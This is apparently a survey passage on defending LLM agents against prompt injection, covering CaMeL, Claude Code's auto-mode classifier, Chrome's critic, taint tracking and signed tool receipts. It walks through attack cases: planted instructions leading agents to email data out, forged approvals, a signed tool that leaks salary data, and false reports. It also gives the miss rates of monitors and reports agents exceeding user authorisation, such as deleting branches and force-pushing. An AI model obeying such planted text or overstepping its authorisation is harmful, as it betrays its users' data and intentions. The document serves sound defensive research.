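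Protecting each planner separately can fail when agents give each other tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator assigned the work, a second agent queried a database of job applicants, and a third sent Slack messages and emails.

The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the applicants. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the same information to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both hid the planted text from their planners, but the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planner read the planted text and added the email to its plan.

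Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner reads the instruction but receives the data only as a variable whose contents it cannot read.

On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Separate copies still leave a gap, which an informed attacker can target. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest with the strongest models.

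The invented company has the same problem, because its roles pass findings to each other in ordinary prose. If the log analyst's summary becomes part of the planner's instructions, the planner is reading a visitor's text even if it never opens the log.

### False answers in the right form

Restricting an answer doesn't make it true. Suppose the company's planner has a quarantined reader check whether the log contains approval for a security test from 203.0.113.9. The reader may answer "yes" because it treats the fake notice as genuine, even if it follows no hidden command. If the planner then puts the address on the allow list, the attack succeeds even though the reader could give only one of three answers. Eisenach and colleagues make the same point about a wrong "no."

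The company can reduce this risk by choosing its questions carefully. It can ask how many logins from the address failed, since the server records those failures itself. It should look for approval in a source that visitors can't write to. If no such source exists, the planner should ask an employee, because another question about the same log would give the visitor another chance to influence the answer.

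Free-text results can be false too, even if the planner never opens them. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the reader to produce an empty summary. The planner sends the empty summary to the right person, as the user asked. A policy could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but it would also block accurate summaries of untrusted emails.

People may also see text that the planner can't. In Willison's original design, the controller shows the user the quarantined model's summary, which he warns could persuade users to copy private data into an attacker's website. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, so FIDES checks tool calls but not the final answer. At the invented company, the report writer could still tell managers that an approved test took place, even if the planner kept the attacker's address off the allow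 list.

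## The third view: the action checker never reads untrusted text

Hiding text from the planner also hides information it needs, and FIDES and CaMeL both completed fewer tasks as a result. Under the third view, the agent doing the work can read everything. A separate action checker decides whether each proposed action may go ahead, and it never receives tool output.

This can work because a checker can often judge an action without knowing what prompted it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a file containing instructions for an agent to send the project's passwords and keys to a web address "for validation". The checker doesn't need to read the file to reject this action, because the user never asked the agent to send secrets to an outside address. Even if planted text has taken over the agent, the attacker still needs an action that looks legitimate to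 a second model that never read the text.

At the invented company, the action checker looked in the log for evidence of permission and found the visitor's fake notice. On the third view, it would receive only an employee's request to investigate the failed logins and the planner's proposal to put 203.0.113.9 on the allow list. Nothing in the request authorises that change, so the checker should block it.

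Even this checker reads some untrusted material, because the agent writes its proposals after reading tool output. Under the combination rule, a proposal based on the log has level 0, so a checker with a floor of 2 couldn't read the action it has to judge. The third view therefore needs an exception for proposed actions. An attacker can try to exploit that exception, for example by getting the agent to copy a misleading sentence into a message or a file name.

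### What Claude Code's classifier receives

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands, and users approved 93% of these prompts. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a second Claude model that approves or blocks actions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

Claude Code automatically allows file searches, most file reads and most edits inside the project folder, without sending them to the classifier. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents. Auto mode suspends any broad permissions the user has granted, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

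The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes tool outputs, which is the main defence against prompt injection at this stage. It also removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't win approval by, for instance, claiming that the user has already agreed.

Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for Claude Code lists another input to the checker, a project file called `CLAUDE.md` that holds standing instructions. Anyone who can edit that file can add text that the checker reads, so teams should protect it as they would a security policy. The documentation's promise to remove tool results covers only requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. As worded, it doesn't cover the many sessions in which Anthropic's servers now carry out the review instead.

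### Two stages and a separate scan

Suppose Claude Code fetches a web page with a planted instruction and then proposes a shell command:

1. A separate probe scans the page before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning. The agent still receives the page.
2. The classifier's first stage gives a one-token answer on whether to block the command. Its prompt tells it to block in case of doubt.
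3. If the first stage blocks the command, the second stage considers the same input again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the second stage blocks it too, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Subagents need extra checks. The main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in a subagent's conversation, so any task would look authorised. This is close to the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, and then each action the subagent takes. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did and its final report.

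That last review doesn't follow the third view, because the classifier reads a report that the subagent may have written after reading untrusted text. If the classifier objects, the main agent still gets the report, with a warning at the top.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The "overeager" set contains real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, such as deleting branches on a shared server when asked to "clean up old branches".

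| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain, because it comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

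These figures measure the whole pipeline, so they don't isolate the effect of hiding tool output. Measuring that effect would require running the same tests on a classifier that reads tool output. Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and tool results to the classifier's input and reports that performance on the overeager actions got worse, but it gives no numbers. It suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to judge and gives the agent's own account less influence. Because the reported comparison added both kinds of text, it doesn't show whether tool results alone hurt performance.

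Anthropic also tried a version that received only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but inferred the user's consent too readily. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The classifier could already see the user's message, so showing it more tool output wouldn't obviously have helped.

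### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

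The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

The prompt injection results are weak evidence that auto mode stops attacks, because almost none succeeded without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator hired by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks off.

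The same test gives clearer evidence that action checkers can help when the agent is easier to mislead. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. This comparison doesn't show whether keeping tool output from the reviewer makes a difference. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that auto mode has solved prompt injection for Claude Code's users.

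Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier had missed dangerous actions partly because it had too little information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public or contained unsaved changes. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by adding this kind of information, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld.

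### A job the user never named

Anthropic acknowledges that hiding tool output makes some actions harder for the classifier to judge. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job on a shared computing cluster, and the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123". If the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against injection.

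In a similar case from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode blocks such actions, but it can also delay a user whose agent has found the right job.

The agent can sometimes supply the missing information. For example, the classifier blocks a forced delete if the command names its target only through a variable that the classifier can't resolve. The agent can then repeat the command with the full path.

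In other cases, ordinary code can look up a specific fact. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether such work exists. Teams can also write code that adds a note for the classifier to a tool call's result. This resembles the restricted answers in the second view.

The invented company could use such a note to tell its checker whether the security team's register lists an approved test from 203.0.113.9. The note shouldn't quote the log, because the checker would then read the visitor's words again.

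The checker would also have trouble with the correct response to the attack. If the planner proposed blocking 203.0.113.9, the checker couldn't see the failed logins that justify the block. If a planted log line led the planner to propose blocking a customer's address instead, that proposal would look the same to the checker. Code that counts failed logins for the address would help distinguish the two.

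### Commands with hidden effects

Sometimes even the agent doesn't know what a command will do. `make clean` usually deletes files left over from an earlier build, but a file in the project defines what it deletes, and that could include the source code. A checker that reads only the command can't tell which files will be deleted.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the command first in a sealed environment that can be restored. Their system, CAPER, gives the checker a short report of the files the command changed, the connections it attempted and any protected files it read. If the checker objects, CAPER undoes the changes.

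Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER in Claude Code reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0% of tasks on one benchmark. On a second benchmark, which the researchers built to hide harm inside the tools that a command runs, the rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both checkers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so these results don't measure how well Anthropic's own classifier model performs.

On the second benchmark, Wu and colleagues also varied how much their own checker could read. "Safe commands blocked" refers to identical commands in projects where the tool was harmless.

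| Checker receives | Harmful outcomes | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Showing the checker the full conversation, including shortened tool outputs, prevented a lot of harm but caused more false alarms. The apparent conflict with Anthropic's experience may be due to the different dangers tested. Anthropic's set contained agents that went too far, whereas the tools in this test did something their names didn't reveal.

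The checker did best when it read the observed effects and none of the conversation. This supports a modified version of the third view, in which the checker gets reliable facts about the action instead of the text that led to it. But the report of effects can include changed lines from files, and an attacker could plant text in those lines. Wu and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to get past CAPER.

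### Chrome's critic and origin sets

Google uses an isolated checker in Chrome's browsing agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planner that reads web pages and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that vets each proposed action. The Critic receives only metadata about the action and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If the Critic rejects it, the planner can try again or return control to the user.

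Parker says Willison's two-model design and CaMeL partly inspired the Critic, but Google isolates the checker instead of the planner. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes the Critic this way.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. It identifies them by origin, roughly a site's address, which browsers already use to keep pages from different sites apart. Each task has one set of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. Suppose a user wants the ingredients from a recipe site added to a shopping cart. The recipe site can be read-only, but the agent needs to click and type on the shop's site. If a comment under the recipe tells the agent to open the user's webmail, a gating function that never reads web content must approve the new origin before the agent can open it.

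The first version tracked only the set in which the agent could both read and act. A separate check limits the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, because an address can itself leak private data.

Neither check would necessarily stop a fake review that steers the agent towards a worse product, because the shop is an approved site and the user asked the agent to add a product to the cart. Parker and Berschadski give no figures on how often the Critic blocks attacks or legitimate actions, so its effectiveness is hard to judge from outside.

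### A plan made before the agent reads anything

The classifier and the Critic check actions as they come up. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), a model instead writes a plan before the agent reads any tool output. The plan, called an intent graph, lists the tools the task should need, any limits on their inputs and the order of the steps. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the plan.

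In one of Shavit's examples, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The plan allows calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an outside address, but the code blocks the email because the plan doesn't allow sending email.

The plan often leaves out steps that a task needs, so a second model, the reasoning guardian, reviews the calls that the code has flagged. It receives the user's request, the plan, the earlier calls without their outputs, the flagged call and the reason for the flag. It can run simple checks, such as whether a recipient's name appears in the request. If its reply can't be interpreted, the call stays flagged.

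Shavit tested this on recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o. On 76 held-out tasks, attacks succeeded in 45.7% of runs without a defence. The full plan check cut this to 3.3% but flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks.

Shavit then exempted tools that only look up the user's own data and tested the guardian on the calls that were still flagged in two versions of the system. The guardian cleared 9 of 41 harmless calls (22%) in the first version and 7 of 28 (25%) in the second. It cleared none of the 242 harmful calls in the first version or the 226 in the second. In the second version, which didn't enforce the order of steps, the share of harmless tasks with a flag fell from 27.6% to 21.1%.

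The guardian makes the plan check less disruptive, but it can't catch an attack that the plan allows. It also has the "job abc123" problem, because it can't check where a value came from without seeing tool output. Shavit says the guardian tends to keep the flag in such cases.

The results from recorded runs may also overstate the protection, because a live agent might find another route after a block. When Shavit ran a live trial with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the trial couldn't show whether the system helped. A simpler defence from AgentDojo is a strong alternative. A model picks the tools from the task description before the agent starts, which cut successful attacks to 6.5% without reducing the number of completed tasks.

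*PlanGuard* (2026) also compares the agent's actions with a plan that another model makes from the user's request and the tool descriptions. If the agent picks an expected tool but gives it unexpected inputs, a verifier reads the agent's reasoning to decide whether the difference matters. Auto mode's classifier is designed not to see that reasoning.

### Checkers that read the untrusted text

The argument against this view is that a checker can't recognise a planted instruction without reading it. Suppose an agent emails a report to the right person, but planted text has led it to add a phishing advertisement. A checker that doesn't read tool output may see the advertisement in the email, but it can't determine whether the advertisement came from the user's own material.

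*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its monitor the text that seems to have led to an action. The system selects three passages of about 210 tokens each using a language model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. A second model reads these passages together with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules on what counts as an injection. If it finds an injection, it quotes the planted instruction, and the system can stop the agent and warn the user.

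On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to at most 1%. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. Results were similar with seven agent models, and task completion fell by at most 4 percentage points. These losses are much smaller than those of CaMeL and FIDES, although the tests used different models and attacks.

On AgentDyn, a newer and harder benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues found it difficult to avoid such losses because legitimate instructions in the data can look like malicious ones. Each check also took about eight seconds, so they suggest using AgentWatcher only for risky actions.

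*ActGuard* (2026) goes further and gives its verifier the complete history of tool results. To limit the damage from mistakes, the verifier can mark only passages that an earlier step flagged as suspicious.

A monitor that reads planted text can be misled by it. Wang and colleagues tested attacks adapted to AgentWatcher, but Shavit did not test any such attacks against the guardian. Neither approach stops every attack. Willison (2026) reports successful attacks on auto mode, and a few attacks also got past AgentWatcher in its developers' tests.

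The harm that untrusted text can do depends largely on what the checker searches it for. The invented company's checker searched the log for permission, so the fake notice could turn a refusal into an approval. AgentWatcher searches for attacks, so planted text could keep it from raising an alarm but wouldn't gain any new authority.

Claude Code and Chrome both use this difference. They scan incoming text for injections, and the scan can add a warning in Claude Code or block an action in Chrome. The models that approve actions don't receive that text.

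## The fourth view: every role may read, and actions are restricted afterwards

Each of the first three views keeps some role from reading text it could have used. The invented company's planner had no information about the password guessing, and its action checker had no access to the failed logins that would justify blocking 203.0.113.9. The fourth view lets every role read whatever it needs. Planted text in a model's context changes nothing outside the model until the role sends a message, edits a file or calls some other tool, so the controls belong at that point.

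The company's planner would then read the whole log, including the visitor's fake notice, and might well treat the notice as genuine. But ordinary code would record that the planner had read level 0 data, and would block any change to the firewall until an employee approved it or a fresh planner took over.

This approach accepts that the model may be fooled. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) assumes that prompt injection can succeed and examines whether the surrounding software then carries out the call the attacker wanted.

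### What a role may still do after reading

Some versions of the rule apply to a whole session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, lists three properties an agent can have: processing untrustworthy inputs, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these in one session. An agent that reads strangers' email must therefore give up either private data or outward actions.

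ChatGPT has an optional setting that limits its outward actions. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode, which gives an attacker who plants text fewer ways to extract private data. Willison (2026) reports that the setting reached personal accounts in June 2026. With the setting on, ChatGPT still reads uploaded files, and OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in one could cause a wrong answer.

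Other versions take effect at the first untrusted read. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a policy engine outside the model that marks the model as contaminated once it has read external content. The model may still summarise, classify and analyse, and it may write ordinary files, which the engine labels as derived from untrusted data. High-risk actions fail or need approval, and the model regains its permissions only after a context reset or a decision made outside the model. This is close to Biba's low-water-mark rule, with exceptions for work that seems harmless.

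An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to undo such a restriction. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) points out that if the system withdraws its approval for a command after an untrusted read, an agent that can still write to the settings can grant the approval again. The restriction therefore has to cover the settings too, and turn off any automatic approval that was already on. Similarly, restoring a saved copy of an agent's state can bring back permissions that the owner has since revoked. *ClawMMU* (2026), which applies the low-water-mark rule to agents' memory, includes protection against this.

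Blocking every sensitive action after a read would prevent a lot of useful work, so some systems check each argument of a tool call separately. *APEX* (2026) traces an AgentDojo task in which the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice announces an increase of €100, and an attacker has added an instruction to change the recipient. The system lets the notice supply only the size of the increase and takes the recipient from the bank's records. When the agent proposes the attacker's account, the check rejects it. The check wouldn't catch an attacker who changed the €100 to €1,000, because the notice is the permitted source for that number.

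### Language-Based Agent Control

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built the low-water-mark rule into the programming language that their agents use. In their system, ELBA, an agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell. Before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it attempts a forbidden kind of action. An existing library, LIO, then tracks trust labels while the program runs.

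Suppose an agent has to write a Slack message based on what other people have posted:

1. The main agent starts a subagent in a separate computation with its own label.
2. The subagent has tools and can use them.
3. When the subagent reads untrusted posts, its label drops. From then on, LIO blocks the tool calls that its new label doesn't permit.
4. The subagent returns the message in a closed container. The main agent keeps its own label as long as it doesn't look inside.
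5. The main agent passes the container to the sending tool, which checks the recipient and the contents against the policy.

The quarantined reader in Willison's design never has tools, whereas ELBA's subagent loses only the actions that become risky because of what it has read. ELBA's agents can also choose their next step after seeing data, while CaMeL writes its whole program in advance.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. With so few tasks, ELBA's lead with policies on is uncertain for some models, but it is clearer in the larger set of runs with attacks. ELBA also took about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

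All four models resisted every attack even with policies off, so these runs couldn't show whether the policies stop attacks. Zhou and colleagues then simulated a complete takeover. Whenever a subagent's input contained the planted instruction, they deleted the subagent's real task and left only that input, so the subagent treated the attacker's instruction as its task. They ran 735 such attacks on each model with policies on and 735 with policies off.

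| Model | Attacks stopped, policies off | Attacks stopped, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The 100% figures include 29 runs that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful attacks. In those runs, the agent only opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the runs by hand and found no security violation.

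This is good evidence for the fourth view's main claim, because the policies held even when the attacker fully controlled the subagent. But it comes from one set of Slack tasks, and the policies also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

### An experiment with four agents

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, put the controls at the last step of a chain. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task on in a fixed order. A Researcher gathers information, a Validator approves or rejects the task, and an Executor acts on a database of email records. The Researcher and Validator both use the model Gemma 4 31B.

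Before acting, the Executor checks for a signed, single-use token that ties an approval to one task. It also checks a policy, written in ordinary code, that determines whether the proposed action may be performed on the data involved. The policy check never reads retrieved text. Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with each of three random seeds.

Their first attack, memory poisoning, replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals and signed them with the system's real key. Every unsafe action went through without the Executor's checks, and none went through with both checks in place.

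The experiment was set up so that the Validator stayed compromised in every trial. The routine never called the model, so the result does not measure how easily poisoned memory would mislead a working Validator. It does show that the Executor can contain a Validator that has failed completely.

Safin and colleagues then turned on one check at a time to find out which had stopped the attack. The token alone made no difference, because an attacker with the signing key can produce valid tokens. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action. They ran this comparison with only one seed and didn't test an attacker without the key, against whom the token should help.

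In the main runs, the policy's verdict on each task matched the labels that Safin and colleagues used for grading. The 0% rate of unsafe actions therefore shows that the Executor followed a policy that already contained the right answers. To address this, they repeated the attacks with a hand-written list of the data each type of action may touch. The list did not use the grading labels, and unsafe actions stayed at 0%. It also agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same group wrote the tasks and the list.

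### A forged approval that stopped legitimate work

In the second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The attack led to no unsafe actions, even with the Executor's checks turned off, because the Validator rejected every unsafe task.

The Validator also rejected many safe tasks. With the Executor's checks on, the system blocked 49.1% of legitimate tasks, but the rate varied widely between seeds, with a confidence interval of 28% to 70%. With the checks off, it blocked 59.3%. The checks can't have caused that difference, because they run only after the Validator has approved a task.

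The attacker couldn't trigger a forbidden action but could still stop about half of the legitimate work just by getting the Validator to read a suspicious sentence. This is a problem for the claim that reading does no harm by itself.

Safin and colleagues reduced the damage by adding an Observer, an extra call to the same model that removes forged approvals before the Validator reads the Researcher's summary. The Observer can't approve or block actions itself. With it, the share of legitimate tasks blocked fell to 7.4%. The Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the Executor stopped all of them.

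The forged approvals were blatant, and the Observer removed them in 97.2% of the attacked runs. Safin and colleagues expect subtler forgeries to be harder to separate from legitimate text. The Observer also brings back some of the filtering that the fourth view was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When the product is text

An Executor's actions are easy to identify because they change a database. A log analyst or report writer mainly produces text, so it needs permission to write. The defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* classifies summarising and analysis as low-risk, and Lockdown Mode doesn't restrict ChatGPT's answers.

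Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, show what can get through as a result. They gave agents 13 tasks with simulated tools for actions such as sending email, writing files and changing industrial settings. Reference monitors of increasing strictness checked each proposed tool call. The agents used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and faced 156 attacks under each defence.

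| Control on actions | Attacks carried out, 1.5B model | Attacks carried out, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Basic checks on arguments | 10% | 21% |
| Stricter checks on arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1% | 8% |

Under the strictest monitor, which also restricted where confidential data could go, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs. The monitor stopped nearly all of these calls without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. The test design partly guaranteed this result, because the monitor's permissions matched the list that Aljumaily and colleagues used to decide which actions were unauthorised.

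The exceptions were 2 attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one, all in the same task. The agent had to write a report on pressure readings, and planted text led it to write a false one. Writing the report was a permitted action, so the monitor let it through. If the 156 attacks were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, each task faced 12, so the larger model falsified this report every time.

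The automatic scoring may have missed some false reports, because it counted only those that contained the attacker's exact phrase. When two reviewers checked samples by hand, one of them flagged a report the scoring had missed, which called the pressure nominal in different words.

Aljumaily and colleagues rate the severity of each action by the tool it uses. Writing a file scores 3 out of 10 and changing an industrial setting scores 9, so writing a false pressure report to a file counts as minor. That score probably understates the harm when engineers rely on the report to decide whether a plant is safe.

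Stricter checks on arguments can't solve this, so Aljumaily and colleagues suggest that people review what an agent writes after it has read untrusted data. In their simulations, this review reduced the average harm caused by a fully compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26 out of 10. They assumed an error rate for reviewers rather than testing real reviewers. A reviewer would also need the original pressure readings, since a false report can look normal.

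Controls on actions can protect some kinds of text. Zhou and colleagues had an ELBA agent compile bibliographies and allowed it to write only entries fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. None of its 925 citations had incorrect details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. This works because the agent can copy each entry whole from a trusted source. An account of a security incident can't be copied this way because the agent has to combine and interpret evidence to write it.

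### Judgment integrity

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing protection *judgment integrity*. Its example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. An author adds a sentence claiming that leading experts consider the paper the best work in its field, and the agent gives the paper a better review. The sentence contains no instruction, and the agent makes no unauthorised tool call.

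They define the property by comparing two versions of the same data. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the untrusted data and $J(q,d)$ the agent's decision, such as a review score. Let $\delta$ be an addition that wouldn't change the answer of someone who reasoned correctly. Judgment integrity requires that, for every such addition,

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d),$$

where $d \oplus \delta$ is the data with the addition. In the example, the paper should get the same score with and without the boast.

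*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) similarly compares how an agent ranks a listing with and without a claim planted in it. Such tests can reveal a failure, but they can't show that the equation holds for every possible addition.

Qu and colleagues consider judgment integrity harder to enforce than limits on tool calls. Code can compare a tool's name and arguments with a policy, or trace where an argument came from. But a reviewing agent has to read the paper as evidence, so a system can't isolate its judgment from the paper. They conclude that CaMeL doesn't protect judgment at all. Filters that remove planted instructions help in some cases but offer no guarantee.

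One objection is that the property is too vague to be useful. Qu and colleagues accept that it is hard to formalise, but argue that naming it exposes a gap in existing defences. The hard part is deciding which additions are irrelevant. Praise in a scientific paper is easy to classify, but a forged log entry is harder, because an analyst may reason correctly from the log and still reach a false conclusion. The equation doesn't clearly cover that case, although the harm is the same.

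At the invented company, once the planner had read the log, it would need an employee's approval to add 203.0.113.9 to the allow list. The employee might approve the change if the log analyst had treated the visitor's fake notice as real in its summary.

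## Does a signature make tool output safe for a restricted role?

All four views require a way to decide which data a role may trust. A signature looks like a good test because ordinary code can check it without interpreting the text, so an attacker can't get past it with clever wording. The invented company could let its planner and action checker read only signed tool output.

That rule would block the visitor's fake notice only until the web server started signing its log. Whether a restricted role can safely read signed data depends on what the signature covers and who wrote the text.

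### Four things a signature can cover

| Signed item | What a valid signature shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The publisher issued this description of the tool | Whether the description is harmless and matches the code |
| Software release | The publisher issued exactly this code | What the code does with the data it receives |
| Record of a call | The signer recorded this call and its result | Whether the result is true |
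| Returned data | A known system sent exactly this data | Who wrote the words in it, and whether they are true |

Tool definitions matter because the model reads a tool's description before using the tool. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a "Fact of the Day" tool whose description contains hidden instructions that could leak a user's whole WhatsApp history. It also describes tools that change after the user has approved them.

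If the agent's software keeps a copy of the approved definition, it can detect a changed description, even one with a valid signature, but not changed behaviour behind the same description. Old definitions keep their valid signatures, so the software also has to check the version to stop a server from returning to a definition with known flaws.

### Signed software that leaks data

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents and also contains hidden code. When the agent gives it a salary sheet, the tool extracts the text and secretly keeps a copy. Later the agent gives it an invoice, which the tool is allowed to send to an outside text-recognition service. The hidden code adds the salary sheet to that request. The signature is valid and the destination is allowed, but the service is not authorized to receive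 the salary data.

They tested this tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and destinations a tool can use. The leak succeeded in every trial under all seven configurations, although MCPGuard blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address when its strongest network controls were on. Similarly, across 91 other variants of the attack, a list of allowed destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server but none of the 20 that sent it to an allowed destination.

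Their solution runs each call in temporary copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the other arrangements they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. But this protects only against leaks, so a signed log tool with hidden code could still falsely report that there had been no failed logins.

### One tool receipt, field by field

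A receipt is a signed record of a single tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses receipts to catch models that invent tool calls or misreport the results. The agent's runtime, the ordinary code that carries out tool calls, writes each receipt and keeps the signing key away from the model.

Suppose the company's planner asks a log tool for failed logins from 203.0.113.9. The receipt would contain these fields:

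| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier for the receipt |
| `tool_name` | The log-search tool |
| `input_hash` | A hash of the query |
| `output_hash` | A hash of the complete raw answer |
| `result_count` | The number of results, say 412 |
| `facts` | Values the runtime extracted by fixed rules, such as the address |
| `timestamp_ms` | The time of the call |
| `duration_ms` | How long the call took |
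| `signature` | A code calculated from some of the other fields with a secret key |

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different one. With secret key $K$, the signature is

$$\text{HMAC-SHA256}_K(\text{id} \mid \text{tool name} \mid \text{input hash} \mid \text{output hash} \mid \text{timestamp}).$$

This formula, as printed, omits the result count, the facts and the duration, so changing the count would not invalidate the signature, although Basu says it would. A checker with the raw answer could recount the results, but one that has only the receipt would miss the change. Anyone adopting this design should include those fields in the signature.

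HMAC also uses the same key to create and check signatures, so any role that can check a receipt can forge one. The company should keep the key in its reference monitor or use public-key signatures, which other software can check but not create.

The receipt ties the answer to the company's runtime, not to the log server, so if someone altered the answer before it reached the runtime, the receipt would record the altered version. Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial agent responses. It caught 91% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. Claims it rated "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the exceptions came from tools that had returned wrong data with a valid receipt.

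### Checking the receipt before a role reads

Before the planner receives the answer, the reference monitor should make four checks:

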